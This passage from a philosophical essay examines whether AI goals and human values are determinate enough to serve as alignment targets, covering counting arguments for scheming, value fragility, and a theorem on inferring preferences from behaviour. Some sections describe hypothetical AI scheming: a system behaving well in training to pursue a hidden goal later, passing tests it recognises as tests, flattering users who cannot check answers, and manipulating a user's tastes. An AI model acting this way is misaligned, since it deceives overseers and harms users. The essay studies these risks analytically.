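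Counting possibilities gives a probability only if each is equally likely, and the result then depends on how we list them. Belrose and Pope cite Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random within the circle. Similarly, no way of listing possible AI goals seems more correct than the others.

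One way to defend the counting argument is to say that it makes sense to assign equal probabilities only to whatever is most basic in the explanation. If an AI system had a slot for its goal and a separate engine that pursued whatever was in the slot, we might count goals even though we mustn't count behaviours. Belrose and Pope call the view that goals are basic in this sense goal realism. They defend the opposing view, goal reductionism, which holds that we talk about goals to sort patterns of behaviour. On this view, a network learns many rules of thumb that different situations trigger, and people may or may not find it useful to sum these up as a goal. Belrose later explained that this part of their essay was "an argument in the alternative", which readers need only if they still believe in some form of counting.

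The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked what a frog is snapping at when it snaps at a fly. Where small black dots in the air are usually flies, a frog that aims at black dots catches as many flies as a frog that aims at flies, so natural selection can't favour one over the other, however varied the ponds. Fodor thought there must still be a fact about which trait the frog has, and he concluded that something was wrong with the theory of natural selection.

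Belrose and Pope agree with Rosenberg that Fodor's mistake was to assume a perfectly precise inner goal. Selection only had to produce frogs that behave well enough in the situations they are likely to meet. Belrose and Pope think that training has the same task, and that people who demand exactly the right inner goal are repeating Fodor's mistake. In their view, a system that behaves in the right way is aimed at the right things in every sense that matters in practice. They put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

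This version relies on the unstated premise that imprecise aims won't prevent training from producing safe AI systems, since they didn't prevent evolution from producing animals that function. The premise does help with (a). Nothing settles whether a frog wants flies or dots, but a frog that catches flies is no worse off for that. Likewise, an assistant that helps its users in every case is no worse for having a similarly indeterminate goal.

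But the frog does well because the dots in its pond are mostly flies. In a tank where a child drops lead shot past its nose, the same dispositions might make it fill its stomach with shot. Belrose and Pope require a system to behave well in all the situations it is likely to encounter, and worry (c) gives us reason to doubt that a system millions of people will use in unforeseen ways will meet that requirement. They acknowledge that we don't yet know which of a system's learned patterns will dominate in situations unlike its training. Goal reductionism lets us ask that question more plainly, but it doesn't give us a reassuring answer.

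Belrose and Pope also give an example of a system that does harm without having a coherent goal. A hospital's planning software asks a language model for a number of plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice suit and picks the one with the lowest score. As the number of plans grows, they expect the software to find freak plans that are wrongly scored as low-risk, such as having the staff clean the operating room constantly and never perform an operation. But they argue that it wouldn't start blackmailing the hospital's managers to avoid lawsuits. That seems right, and it makes scheming somewhat less of a worry, though the patients would still go without surgery.

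Worry (b) also survives in a modified form. In a footnote, they argue that an agent's goal can't change unless its behavior would change in some possible situation. So even on a reductionist view, two systems that behave the same way in training can have different goals, and their developers might not know which system they had.

### What selection produced when it produced people

Critics of the comparison think people are a more instructive case than frogs, because frogs still live much as their ancestors did and people don't. Natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants, which for most of our history included appetites for sex, sweet food and status. People now use contraception to satisfy the appetite for sex without having children. *Constitutional AI Alignment* quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes that we value many things and that they don't reduce to valuing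 reproductive fitness.

This objection holds that the tu quoque supports the worry about AI. If training resembles natural selection, we already know of one selection process whose most capable products stopped doing what it had favored when their circumstances changed. Human use of contraception shows this whether or not humans have determinate goals, so the objection holds even if goal reductionism is true.

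A single case shows that such a departure can happen, not that it usually does. Unlike natural selection, developers can also anticipate some new circumstances and add examples of them to the training. Whether training resembles selection closely enough to support a forecast is a separate dispute. But anyone who relies on that resemblance for reassurance, as in the argument from the frog, can't easily dismiss it when the example is a human being.

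### Wentworth and Byrnes

In the discussion of the essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth rejected the comparison. He thought the section on goals mixed sound points with philosophical confusion, and that its overall claim was probably mostly true of language models but false of humans. He noted that a reductionist can identify goals with some mechanism inside the agent instead of reducing them to behaviour. He added that a system trained as a whole can still develop separate parts, just as organisms developed distinct organs although evolution shaped them as wholes. A defender of goal reductionism can answer that training algorithms directly make some actions more probable and others less, so behaviour comes first in networks even if it doesn't in people.

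If Wentworth is right, "you too" is false, because people have goals of a kind that language models mostly lack. The reassurance about language models could still hold, but it would depend on facts about those models rather than their similarity to people. It would also apply only to systems of that type, and Wentworth said, with low confidence, that he expected most of the danger to come from future systems with importantly different designs.

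Readers were still disputing the essay in 2025, after the release of GPT-5. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argued that Belrose and Pope were wrong to think that counting predicts networks that can't generalize. In his view, a counting argument and an argument from simplicity are the same. "The goal is helpfulness" is one of many specifications that begin "The goal is". A shorter specification leaves more open, so it can be completed in more ways, and a sensible count will therefore favour simple rules. Plus is much simpler than almost all of its deviant rivals, so the count should favour plus.

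Simplicity is less useful for choosing among goals once a system can scheme. Byrnes's example is a system that wants as much blackness as possible. If it understands its situation, it will give the right answers in training, because that is the best way to get blackness later. It would give the same answers if it had nearly any other goal. New sums usually expose a deviant rule for addition, but a system with a goal like this would pass any test it recognized as a test.

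This is an acute form of worry (b), and the hidden premise does not relieve it. We tolerate people whose motives we can't see, but we also audit them, and a standard reason is that a clerk may behave well only until he has the keys to the safe. Byrnes grants that counting gives negligible evidence unless scheming is already a real possibility for other reasons, and he is unsure that counting is a good way to think about today's language models. A goal reductionist will add that a network may have no separate slot for a goal. Byrnes could restate his point without assuming such a slot, since faultless behaviour in training is compatible with many different dispositions about how to behave later.

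Another participant complained that the argument still proves too much. If "you don't get what you want out of training" were a sound general objection, it seems companies could not successfully train image classifiers and helpful assistants, yet they do. This is a fair reply to the general objection but a weaker one to Byrnes, whose argument is about systems that could have a reason to behave differently after training.

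### Other people as paperclippers

Carlsmith's essay *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024) compares people and machines in a different way. Lawfare describes Carlsmith as a principal author of Claude's constitution, which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends its AI models to have. The essay starts from Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile. For example, a very powerful system given a list of everything people care about except their dislike of boredom might fill the future with one excellent experience, repeated for ever.

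The reasoning behind the claim is a form of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become a bad guide when someone optimizes hard for it. If U is what we really value and V is a slightly wrong version of it, ordinary options that score well on V also score well on U. But a very powerful system searches a far larger set of options, where the two scores may diverge, and the option that scores highest on V may be no better by U than a random one.

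The same reasoning applies to two humans, with U as Alice's values and V as Bob's. Some of Carlsmith's friends approve of repeating the best experience indefinitely, or of living in a pleasant simulation, and by Yudkowsky's reasoning their ethics would destroy nearly everything of worth. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral theories to train lines around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland it doesn't matter which line you take, but later one train goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Similarly, utilitarians and religious believers agree about giving to charity and about stealing from the poor, but would build very different worlds if they had unlimited power, much as plus and quus give the same answers for small numbers but not for large ones.

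Carlsmith finds that common explanations of why AI goals will go wrong also fit people. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects the first artificial minds to be tangles of makeshift parts, whose eventual behaviour depends on how they resolve their inner conflicts. Human minds seem tangled too. Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects false beliefs but doesn't correct ultimate goals in the same way, and this applies equally to people's goals. If slight differences in values are disastrous, then everyone is a "paperclipper" to everyone else, like the imaginary machine that turns the universe into paperclips. People might even have to fear their own future selves, since a book or a love affair could alter their values a little.

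Carlsmith finds this conclusion uncomfortable and doesn't offer it as reassurance about AI. He also says that it isn't Yudkowsky's view. To avoid the conclusion, one must revise some of the assumptions behind it or add a new one, such as that people's values would converge if they reflected for long enough. He thinks that convergence is a convenient assumption that nobody has yet defended. Still, he believes that a great many people with such power would create a far better world than one full of paperclips.

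A reader who wants reassurance could reverse the argument. We don't think it a catastrophe that the people around us have different values, so a slight difference between our values and a machine's shouldn't alarm us either. The hidden premise is that a difference we tolerate in our neighbours is harmless in a machine. The reversed argument has little to do with (a), because it rests on the assumption that every agent has values definite enough to pursue to an extreme. It also fails to remove (b) and (c). We seldom know what our neighbours would do with unlimited power, and we tolerate their different values because they will never have it.

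Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion. When he imagines any agent at all becoming dictator of the universe, the problem starts to seem as much about the balance of power as about values. This reassures him only somewhat, because AI might upset the balances of power that now protect us.

A reader of the essay made the reversed argument more carefully by applying it to population growth. If powerful newcomers who don't share our values make our situation worse, then every birth is bad for everyone already alive, which seems false. Larger populations bring more trade and invention, so few of us would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, even though each of us would have a larger share of the power in the smaller world. The same might hold if the newcomers were AI systems of roughly human ability. The reader added an exception for systems that are warlike,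 don't join our society or form a coalition against us.

Another participant replied that newcomers are usually harmless because people have a lot in common. Almost nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, and most people care to some extent about what happens to others. Perhaps one person in a hundred lacks that concern, and a world where nine in ten lacked it would be frightening. The first reader answered with Adam Smith's point that the butcher and the baker sell us our dinner because it benefits them, and added that even selfish people have reasons to obey the law and protect their reputations.

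They disagree about whether people live together safely because they share values or because no one can gain by defying the rest. Probably both matter. The population argument is good evidence that different values needn't lead to disaster under present conditions, and Yudkowsky's version of the fear tends to leave those conditions out. But an AI system could lack those shared values and no longer need to trade with us. The argument is reassuring only to the extent that we can expect one of the two safeguards to last.

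*Deep Atheism, Existential Optimism, and the Fork in the Fragility of Value* (2026), which Łukasz Stafiniak wrote with Anthropic's model Claude, turns Carlsmith's discomfort into a dilemma for the claim that value is fragile. If human values converge on reflection, they must do so from starting points as distant as Aztec child sacrifice and Scandinavian social democracy, so a mind could begin almost anywhere in that range and still arrive at the same place. If they don't converge, there is no single target for a machine to miss by a little, and what remains is a political problem of a kind people have handled, imperfectly, for thousands of years.

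Stafiniak and Claude don't claim that shared indeterminacy removes the danger. They fear that a powerful system could make one monstrous set of values permanent. Their dilemma counts against the idea that the smallest error must ruin everything, but it gives less reason to dismiss larger errors. The starting points in its first half are all human, while a network may start somewhere no human culture ever has. The second half widens the target from a point to a region, but a machine could still miss it, for example by bringing about a world with no people, which Aztec priests and Norwegian social democrats would both have rejected.

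## The view that human values are too indeterminate to serve as a target

People who accept the parity thesis can draw the opposite lesson. If a person's values are as unsettled as a network's goals, then developers who promise to align AI with human values haven't yet said what they are aiming at, and the similarity does nothing to make the network safe. An alignment target is whatever developers want an AI system's goals or conduct to match, and on this view "human values" doesn't name one thing that a system could match.

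This argument also needs the premise that the admissible interpretations of human values call for very different actions. Otherwise, human values could be vague and still serve as a target, just as an archer can hit a haystack without knowing exactly where its edges are. The main formal argument for the view concerns machines that learn what people want by watching them, and it produces rival interpretations that are exact opposites.

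### Policies, rewards and planners

In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores a system's actions, and the system learns to behave in ways that score well. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards, from observed behaviour to the reward function behind it. The usual methods assume that people choose the best option, or come close. But people forget things, give in to temptation and plan badly, so Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a machine could learn without that assumption. It would have to work out both what a person wants and how well she pursues it. They describe her in these terms:

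- Her policy, $\pi$, is a complete list of what she does in every situation she could be in.
- Her reward function, $R$, gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1, according to how much she values it.
- Her planner, $p$, is the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all her skill, laziness and bias.

A planner and a reward function are compatible with her policy if $p(R) = \pi$, meaning that someone with those wants and that way of choosing would do exactly what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows her whole policy, so watching her for longer would teach it nothing. Even then, they prove the following:

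$$\text{For every } \pi \text{ and every } R, \text{ there is a } p \text{ such that } p(R) = \pi.$$

Let $\pi$ be a person's policy, and let $p$ be the planner that ignores the reward function and always returns $\pi$. Pairing $p$ with any reward function reproduces her behaviour, so her behaviour rules out no reward function.

### Salad by day, cake at night

Suppose a woman always has salad and cake in her kitchen. Whenever she is hungry by day she eats salad, and whenever she is hungry at night she eats cake. Here are four compatible pairs of planner and reward function:

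| Interpretation | Salad by day | Cake by day | Salad at night | Cake at night | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect maximizer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Takes the higher number |
| Perfect minimizer | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Takes the lower number |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Salad by day and cake at night, whatever the numbers |
| Salad lover who errs at night | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher number by day and the lower one at night |

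The woman could be any of four people who behave identically. The maximizer likes exactly what she does, the minimizer dislikes exactly what she does but always does it anyway, and the creature of habit wants nothing. Most of us would probably guess that the woman is the fourth, the salad lover, who means to eat well but weakens in the evening.

The differences matter to anyone who wants to help her. An assistant that stocks her kitchen should bring salad for the day and cake for the night if she is the maximizer, and the reverse if she is the minimizer. If she is the salad lover, it should bring only salad. If she is the creature of habit, it doesn't need to bring anything.

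An assistant can't avoid the problem by hedging. Its regret is how far it falls short of the best it could have done, measured by the person's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever an assistant does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the maximum possible. In the kitchen, the assistant might toss a coin to choose each meal. If the right food is worth 1 and the wrong food −1, it will average 0, halfway between the best and worst results. Weighting the coin towards either food makes the result worse if she wants the other one.

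### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simplicity isn't enough to pick out the sensible interpretation of a person. This answers an obvious objection to the minimizer, which is that such a silly hypothesis is contrived and can be rejected the way scientists reject complicated curves when simpler ones fit the same data.

They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing. Any compatible pair contains the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function yields it. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a few extra lines of code can turn the policy into any of the three absurd pairs. For the creature of habit, the program copies the policy and sets every reward to 0. For the maximizer, it assigns 1 to whatever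 the policy does and 0 to everything else, then adds an instruction to choose the action with the highest reward. The program for the minimizer is the same as the maximizer's, with a couple of minus signs added.

If $(p_\pi, 0)$ is the creature of habit and $(p, R)$ is any other compatible pair, then

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c$$

where $c$ is the small cost of those extra lines. The same inequality holds for the maximizer and the minimizer. All three are about as simple as a compatible pair can be.

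If we negate both the planner and the reward function in any sensible pair, the behaviour stays the same. The salad lover who errs at night can also be described as a salad hater who errs all day and thinks clearly only at night. However good our account of a person is, an account with the opposite values fits her behaviour equally well and is about as simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible pairs are much more complex than absurd ones. The salad lover has one weakness, but a full account of a real person would have to specify hundreds of biases exactly, such as how much seeing an irrelevant number raises the price she will pay for chocolate. People also disagree about which of her choices are mistakes, so the account would contain information about whoever wrote it as well as about her. If the conjecture is right, a machine designed to select simple explanations will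 select absurd ones over sensible ones.

If the conjecture is wrong, simplicity might favor the sensible pair more strongly than their result suggests. Under the usual version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's probability, so an advantage of twenty bits would make the sensible pair about a million times more probable than its opposite. The inequality allows for an advantage of up to $c$. Program length also depends on the programming language. In some language a single character stands for the sensible pair, but we would have to know which pair was sensible to pick out that language.

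One might also object that the argument proves too much, because it applies to physics as well. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and starting conditions. By the same reasoning, a single "law" that specifies everything that ever happens is about as simple as the real laws, yet nobody thinks physics is hopeless. The objection shows that simplicity has limits in every field. But a physicist who adopted the absurd law would still predict every observation correctly. The four interpretations of the woman also predict the same behaviour, but they imply different answers about what to feed her.

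### Assumptions that restore an answer

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think learning what people want is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgments often agree. So people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare the situation to David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from facts about what is.

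Most current methods assume that people are noisily rational, which means that they make random mistakes and make costly ones less often. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the standard formula, in which $U$ is the value a person expects from a choice and $\beta$ measures how reliably she chooses well:

$$P(\text{choice}) \propto e^{\beta\, U(\text{choice})}$$

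This excludes the minimizer and the creature of habit. But suppose the woman values salad at 1 and cake at 0 even at night, and $\beta$ is 2. The formula then predicts that she will eat cake about one night in eight, and the probability that she eats it thirty nights running is less than one in $10^{27}$. If she did so, a machine that relied on the formula would be almost certain that she wants cake at night, and it would be wrong if she really prefers salad but regularly gives in to cake.

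Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming instead that people make rational use of limited time and attention. A tired person might reach for cake because planning a meal takes effort. This assumption makes the minimizer look unlikely, since finding the worst option takes as much thought as finding the best. The machine would also give more weight to choices people had thought about longer, so if the woman deliberates over her salad but grabs the cake without thinking, the salad lover becomes more plausible.

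Zhi-Xuan and colleagues claim only that this "may avoid" the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a similar idea and thought it extremely difficult to put into practice. Even if it works, it doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that part of its appeal is normative, because it tries to make sense of people as rational creatures, so it is the kind of assumption the theorem shows we need.

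In everyday life we would ask her. If she says every morning that she regrets the cake, we take this as a sign that the cake was a mistake. But saying so is also behavior, so it is already part of her policy, and the minimizer could say it too. Her words help only if we assume that she sincerely reports what she wants, which is usually a good assumption.

Without such assumptions, an assistant can't tell whether it is serving her or manipulating her. Suppose it could give her a pill that makes her eat only dry toast. On one account, the pill overrides her love of salad. On another, she is perfectly rational and has always wanted toast in the event of taking the pill. Her behavior with and without the pill fits both accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant might give her the pill even if it thought the second account very improbable, as long as her new tastes were easy enough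 to satisfy. The incentive is stronger if she is not fully rational, since changing her behavior could then produce more reward even by her original values.

### The same table for a network

The theorem applies to AI systems too. The numbers in the table stay the same if "day" becomes questions that users can check for themselves, "night" becomes questions they can't, salad becomes candour and cake becomes flattery. All four rows then fit the assistant trained on ratings, which gave frank advice about taps but praised the ruinous restaurant. It might want exactly this mixture, want the reverse and reliably fail to get it, follow a routine without wanting anything, or value candour everywhere but go wrong when users can't check its answers.

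The theorem uses only the policy, so it applies equally to brains and computer chips. In that respect it supports the parity thesis. But the doubt it raises is different from the one in the quus example. Kripke's sceptic starts from a finite record and asks how the rule continues beyond it. Here we know what the agent would do in every situation, and we ask which of those actions are mistakes, which is the same problem as with Smith, who forgets to carry.

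A theorem about behaviour can't establish that no fact settles what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann write of a "true" decomposition that the machine fails to find, so their result is about what can be learned from behaviour. To conclude that human values are indeterminate, we would also need the premise that nothing inside the person settles what they want.

They consider examining the procedure in a person's head that produces her behaviour. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which he can beat only if he has the last two tens. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confident manner that he holds the tens. If we could read the procedure in her head, we might find that it estimates her chance of winning from the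 cards and has her call when the chance is high, or that it uses Bob's behaviour and has her call when the chance is low.

This would settle the question only if the parts of the procedure mean what we take them to mean. A label such as "chance of winning" is easy to read in a program that someone wrote, but neurons and the numbers in a trained network have no labels. Asking what makes an inner state *about* winning is like asking, as Kripke's sceptic does, what makes a word mean "count" rather than "quount". The theorem therefore leads to indeterminacy only when combined with the sceptic's argument, and anyone who can answer that argument can treat the theorem as a warning about evidence.

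### Disagreement, ignorance and loopholes

The difficulty also arises without any theorem. Suppose a machine learns a person's values by fitting a model of her to her behaviour. If the model allows for no mistakes, it must treat buying a lottery ticket or leaving a seat belt unfastened as something she values doing. A more realistic model allows for laziness, bias and poor foresight. But each kind of error adds another possible explanation for the same act, so her behaviour reveals less about her values as the model becomes more realistic.

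Neural networks offer some hope here, because they often solve problems that have far too many solutions. Belrose and Pope's adding network, for example, got new sums right. We know this because we can check its answers, but nobody has a record of people's true values to check a machine's guesses against. A machine could learn from examples of how people interpret one another, and it would then pick up their normative assumptions and their disagreements.

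Vinding points out in *Is AI Alignment Possible?* that some people think the ideal future contains no sentient beings, while many utilitarians think it contains an enormous number. People also disagree about whether any amount of good can outweigh extreme suffering. Any single goal would conflict sharply with the values of a great many people. This is a serious problem for anyone who speaks of humanity's values, but it isn't indeterminacy, because each person could have definite values that differ from everyone else's, as in Carlsmith's comparison of people with one another.

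Vinding also argues that a single person's values are indeterminate. A brain holds far too little information to represent every being on Earth, let alone every future dilemma, so it can't contain a preference about each of them. Our ancestors ten million years ago had no view about colonizing space, and we likewise have none about states of consciousness we can't yet conceive. New arguments can also reverse a person's values. Vinding switched from classical utilitarianism to a version that prioritizes reducing suffering after encountering a modest number of arguments, and doubts that anyone could have predicted the change from an earlier brain state.

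The argument from information is weaker than it looks, because a short rule can cover cases that nobody has stored or imagined, as the rule for addition does. If someone's only value were to minimize suffering, a few words might settle what she should favour in a distant galaxy. Vinding's argument therefore works only if people's values can't be reduced to such a rule. Most people's probably can't, since they care about many things and have no formula for trading them off. The woman who wanted to live near the sea hadn't even settled how near. But unlike Kripke's sceptic, Vinding doesn't question ordinary cases, and accepts that we can still build rough compromise rules into machines.

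Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, argue that writing our values down won't be enough to fix how a machine interprets them. Their Interpretation Problem is that any rule or goal has an unlimited number of interpretations, so a clever machine may find one that is not incorrect but that we wouldn't approve of. They draw on Wittgenstein's idea that no rule can contain the criteria for its own application. A machine told to make people happy might paralyse their faces into smiles, and if we added a definition of happiness, that would need interpreting too.

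They stress that people exploit rules in the same way. American football players once invented the flying wedge, in which the whole team linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. No rule prohibited it. The sport banned it because it was dangerous and dull, and went against the skill and flair that people wanted from the game. People may not have realised until then how much they valued those things. Similarly, tax lawyers keep finding loopholes and legislators keep closing them.

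These examples conflate two problems. The football players obeyed the rules as everyone understood them, without reinterpreting any, and the rules turned out to be bad. Such a loophole can exist even if every word has a definite meaning. The flying wedge does show that people may be unable to state a value until something violates it, which is a good reason not to rely on a list drawn up in advance. The danger also grows with the machine's power to affect the world, as Badea and Artus emphasise. A program that can only play poker can invent any strategy without hurting anyone.

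Their remedy is to show a machine our values instead of telling it rules, and to have it develop a good character while its trainers watch. They recommend values that depend on other people's opinions, such as being trusted, because trainers can measure them. But as with the assistant and its ratings, a machine can win trust by being trustworthy or by lying well, and its trainers may not notice the difference.

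### Asking people what they want

LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that no agent, human or machine, can reliably align its values with another's in complex situations without language. He compares AI systems to employees. In economists' standard model of one party acting on another's behalf, problems come from missing information. If an employer knew everything that her employee knew and did, she could write a contract that made him act as she wished, even if he wanted something else. Agents who share values can also fail for lack of information. If one player thinks of a number and both win a prize if the other guesses it, they want the same thing, but without communication they will probably lose.

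Language can convey such information as precisely as we like, and asking someone what she prefers is much quicker than guessing from her behaviour. LaCroix adds that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and in a footnote he calls this effectively the same as the rule-following problem.

If the two problems were identical, however, language couldn't solve either of them, because Kripke's sceptic would also ask what the employer's words mean. The guessing game assumes that the first player has thought of a number, but if human values are indeterminate, people may have nothing definite to communicate. LaCroix's argument is better suited to the many cases in which people have definite wishes that a machine doesn't know. He claims only that language is necessary for alignment, not that it is sufficient.

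### Choosing a different target

Others accept much of the criticism and conclude that AI should aim at something else. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, considers aligning AI with a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. He cites Armstrong and Mindermann against using revealed preferences, which people show by their choices. Even if we could infer these preferences perfectly, they would be a poor guide, because people sometimes want to harm themselves or others, and those who have had hard lives may learn to want very little.

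Gabriel favours moral principles as the target, and he looks for ones that people could fairly agree on. He doesn't propose to find the true morality and install it in machines, because people would reasonably go on disagreeing about it, and some would be imposing their views on the rest. People might already support some of the same principles for different reasons, as religious believers and secular liberals may both support human rights. Or we might ask, following John Rawls, what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or position in society. They would probably want AI to be safe, and they might insist that it benefit the worst off. A third possibility is combining people's views by something like a vote, though he sees formidable obstacles to that.

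This approach makes some indeterminacy harmless. If two people agree that nobody should be tortured, a developer doesn't need to know what either of them ultimately values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further, arguing that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, often in response to a particular choice, and that some options are so unlike each other that a person neither prefers one nor considers them equal. They conclude that a system should follow standards that suit its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant would do.

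On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants or pretend that one option is best when the choice is hard. Such an assistant could help the woman with the salad and the cake without working out which row of the table describes her. It could ask what she would like in the house, tell her what it has noticed about her evenings, and let her decide. This seems to be an advantage over trying to maximize her reward function.

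But role standards and Gabriel's principles are also expressed in words. A sceptic can say that "good assistant" has so far meant a good assistant until some future date and a flatterer from then on. This is no reason to prefer human values as the target, since the sceptic can reinterpret any phrase in the same way, including "human values" and "stop at a red light".

The milder kind of indeterminacy is a better test. Suppose the woman tells her assistant at noon not to order any more cake, and at eleven at night tells it to order one. "Respect her autonomy" doesn't determine which instruction it should obey. Gabriel acknowledges the same difficulty with public principles. He reports a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converge on five principles, among them justice and fairness, but differ substantially over what the principles mean. Some people who want AI to be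 fair want only unbiased procedures, while others also care about who gains and who loses.

The theorem also applies if a machine learns the new standards from human judgments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when companies collect ratings to train a model, they often ask whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether the rater personally likes it, so in effect they already train models on standards. Suppose most raters see nothing wrong with a sexually demeaning picture. Their verdicts fit a standard that permits such pictures, but they also fit a standard that forbids them, applied by raters who fail to notice the harm. This is the same ambiguity as in the example of the maximizer and the salad lover. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people whom the harm would affect most, partly because they tend to know more about it. That is a sensible normative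 assumption, but it can't be derived from the raters' verdicts alone.

Public standards have an advantage over private preferences because people can settle unclear cases by making a decision. Before the flying wedge was banned, the rules permitted it, and whether it fit the spirit of the game was a matter of opinion. After the ban, players at least knew that they could not use it. Nobody can settle what the woman really wants at night in this way, although she can make up her mind.

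Negotiating every case would be slow and expensive, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems could often follow the norms that people *would* agree on. Unlike an actual agreement, which can create an answer where none existed, a hypothetical one gives an answer only if there is already a fact about what people would have agreed on. Where their values are unsettled, there may be no such fact.

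## The view that human thought is determinate and machine processes are not

The *tu quoque* reply and the case against human values as a target both assume that people are no better off than networks. The American philosopher James Ross rejected that assumption. He accepted what Kripke and Quine had argued about physical things, but he was also certain that people can add. He concluded that adding is not just something physical. Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, argues as follows:

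1. Some thinking, such as adding, has one definite form.
2. No physical process has one definite form.
3. Therefore such thinking is not wholly physical.

He allows that thought may need a physical medium, as it does when we think aloud. But if the argument works, the parity thesis is false in principle, because a network is wholly physical and a person is not.

### Adding and simulating addition

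Suppose a woman adds 11 and 11. According to Ross, she is doing something that would have given 44 if the numbers had been 22 and 22 and she had made no mistake. It applies to every pair of numbers, including those too long for her to read. It doesn't matter that she couldn't finish some sums, just as it wouldn't matter if she couldn't do them in Portuguese. Someone who forgets to carry can also be adding, because adding badly is different from doing something else. A device that fetched each answer in a sealed envelope would not be adding, even if every answer were right.

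Ross's main support for premise 1 comes from logic. *Modus ponens* is the rule that lets us infer "q" from "if p then q" and "p". It is valid, which means it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, whatever p and q are. Ross argues that if someone's reasoning fitted both *modus ponens* and some unreliable rule, it would not be valid. He concludes that anyone who reasons validly must be thinking in one definite form.

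To support premise 2, he adapts Kripke's example. Everything a calculator does fits addition, but it also fits a function that gives the sum for the first $10^{40}$ years and the sum plus one after that. Even an infinite run of outputs might not determine which function a machine computes. Two functions can agree on all the even numbers and differ on the odd ones, so the outputs of a machine that only ever received even numbers would fit both.

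Kripke's sceptic would say that no fact settles whether the calculator adds. Ross draws the stronger conclusion that it doesn't add but only simulates addition. "The machine adds the way puppets walk," he writes. He argues that adding excludes every rival function, and that nothing in the calculator excludes them.

If the same is true of goals, the assistant trained on ratings only simulates wanting, and wants neither to help users nor to win high ratings. That would answer worry (a), since there would be no goal for the facts to determine. It would not answer worry (c), because an assistant that only simulates wanting to flatter can cost the woman with the restaurant her savings as easily as one that really wants to.

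Ross argues that because nothing settles which function a machine process computes, it computes none of them. This inference looks too quick when applied to goals. A woman can want to live near the sea even if nothing settles whether a flat forty minutes from the coast would satisfy her. Ross could reply that addition has no such borderline cases. That is true, but it makes addition a poor model for most of what people want.

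### Ross's reply to "you too"

Ross anticipates the objection that people don't really add either, but only approximate addition, as a drawn triangle approximates a perfect one. In a section called "Retreat from People", he replies that to deny that we can add, we have to know what adding is. Defining addition, or denying that we do it, is itself a thought with one definite form, since otherwise we wouldn't be denying anything in particular. So anyone who makes the denial is having the kind of definite thought they claim nobody can have.

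Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, adds that the denial conflicts with mathematics and logic, on which the natural sciences depend. He also argues that it undermines itself in another way, because if nobody ever reasons validly, then the sceptic doesn't either, and his argument gives nobody a reason to accept its conclusion. Feser directs this at Quine and at Dennett, whose equal treatment of people and machines requires that human thoughts have no determinate content.

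The sceptic has two replies to the point about denial. First, he can reject his opponent's account of what a denial is, as Devitt noted about arguments of this type, and say that his own denial is clear enough to be understood without being perfectly definite, like the sentence "he is bald". Second, he can assume for the sake of argument that "plus" has a determinate meaning, look for the fact that gives it that meaning, and find none. People often adopt an assumption to show that it leads to trouble.

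The point about validity is harder to answer, though its force depends on how far the indeterminacy goes. Suppose nothing settles whether a man follows *modus ponens* or a rule that agrees with it for all premises short enough to read and gives nonsense for longer ones. Every such argument he considers will still lead from true premises to true conclusions. Ross would say that his reasoning isn't valid, since validity concerns all cases, but the man has lost nothing that he relied on. A sceptic who thinks that nothing settles what "if" means even in a six-word sentence has a much more serious problem, because he needs sentences like that to state his case.

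Even complete success here would establish only premise 1. A physicalist, who thinks that people are wholly physical, can agree that people add and conclude that some physical processes have a definite form, which makes premise 2 false. Dispositionalists such as Warren are trying to explain how physical processes can have one. Ross and the physicalist are equally sure that people add, but they disagree about whether Kripke's argument that physical facts can't determine which function is being computed is more certain than the claim that people are wholly physical.

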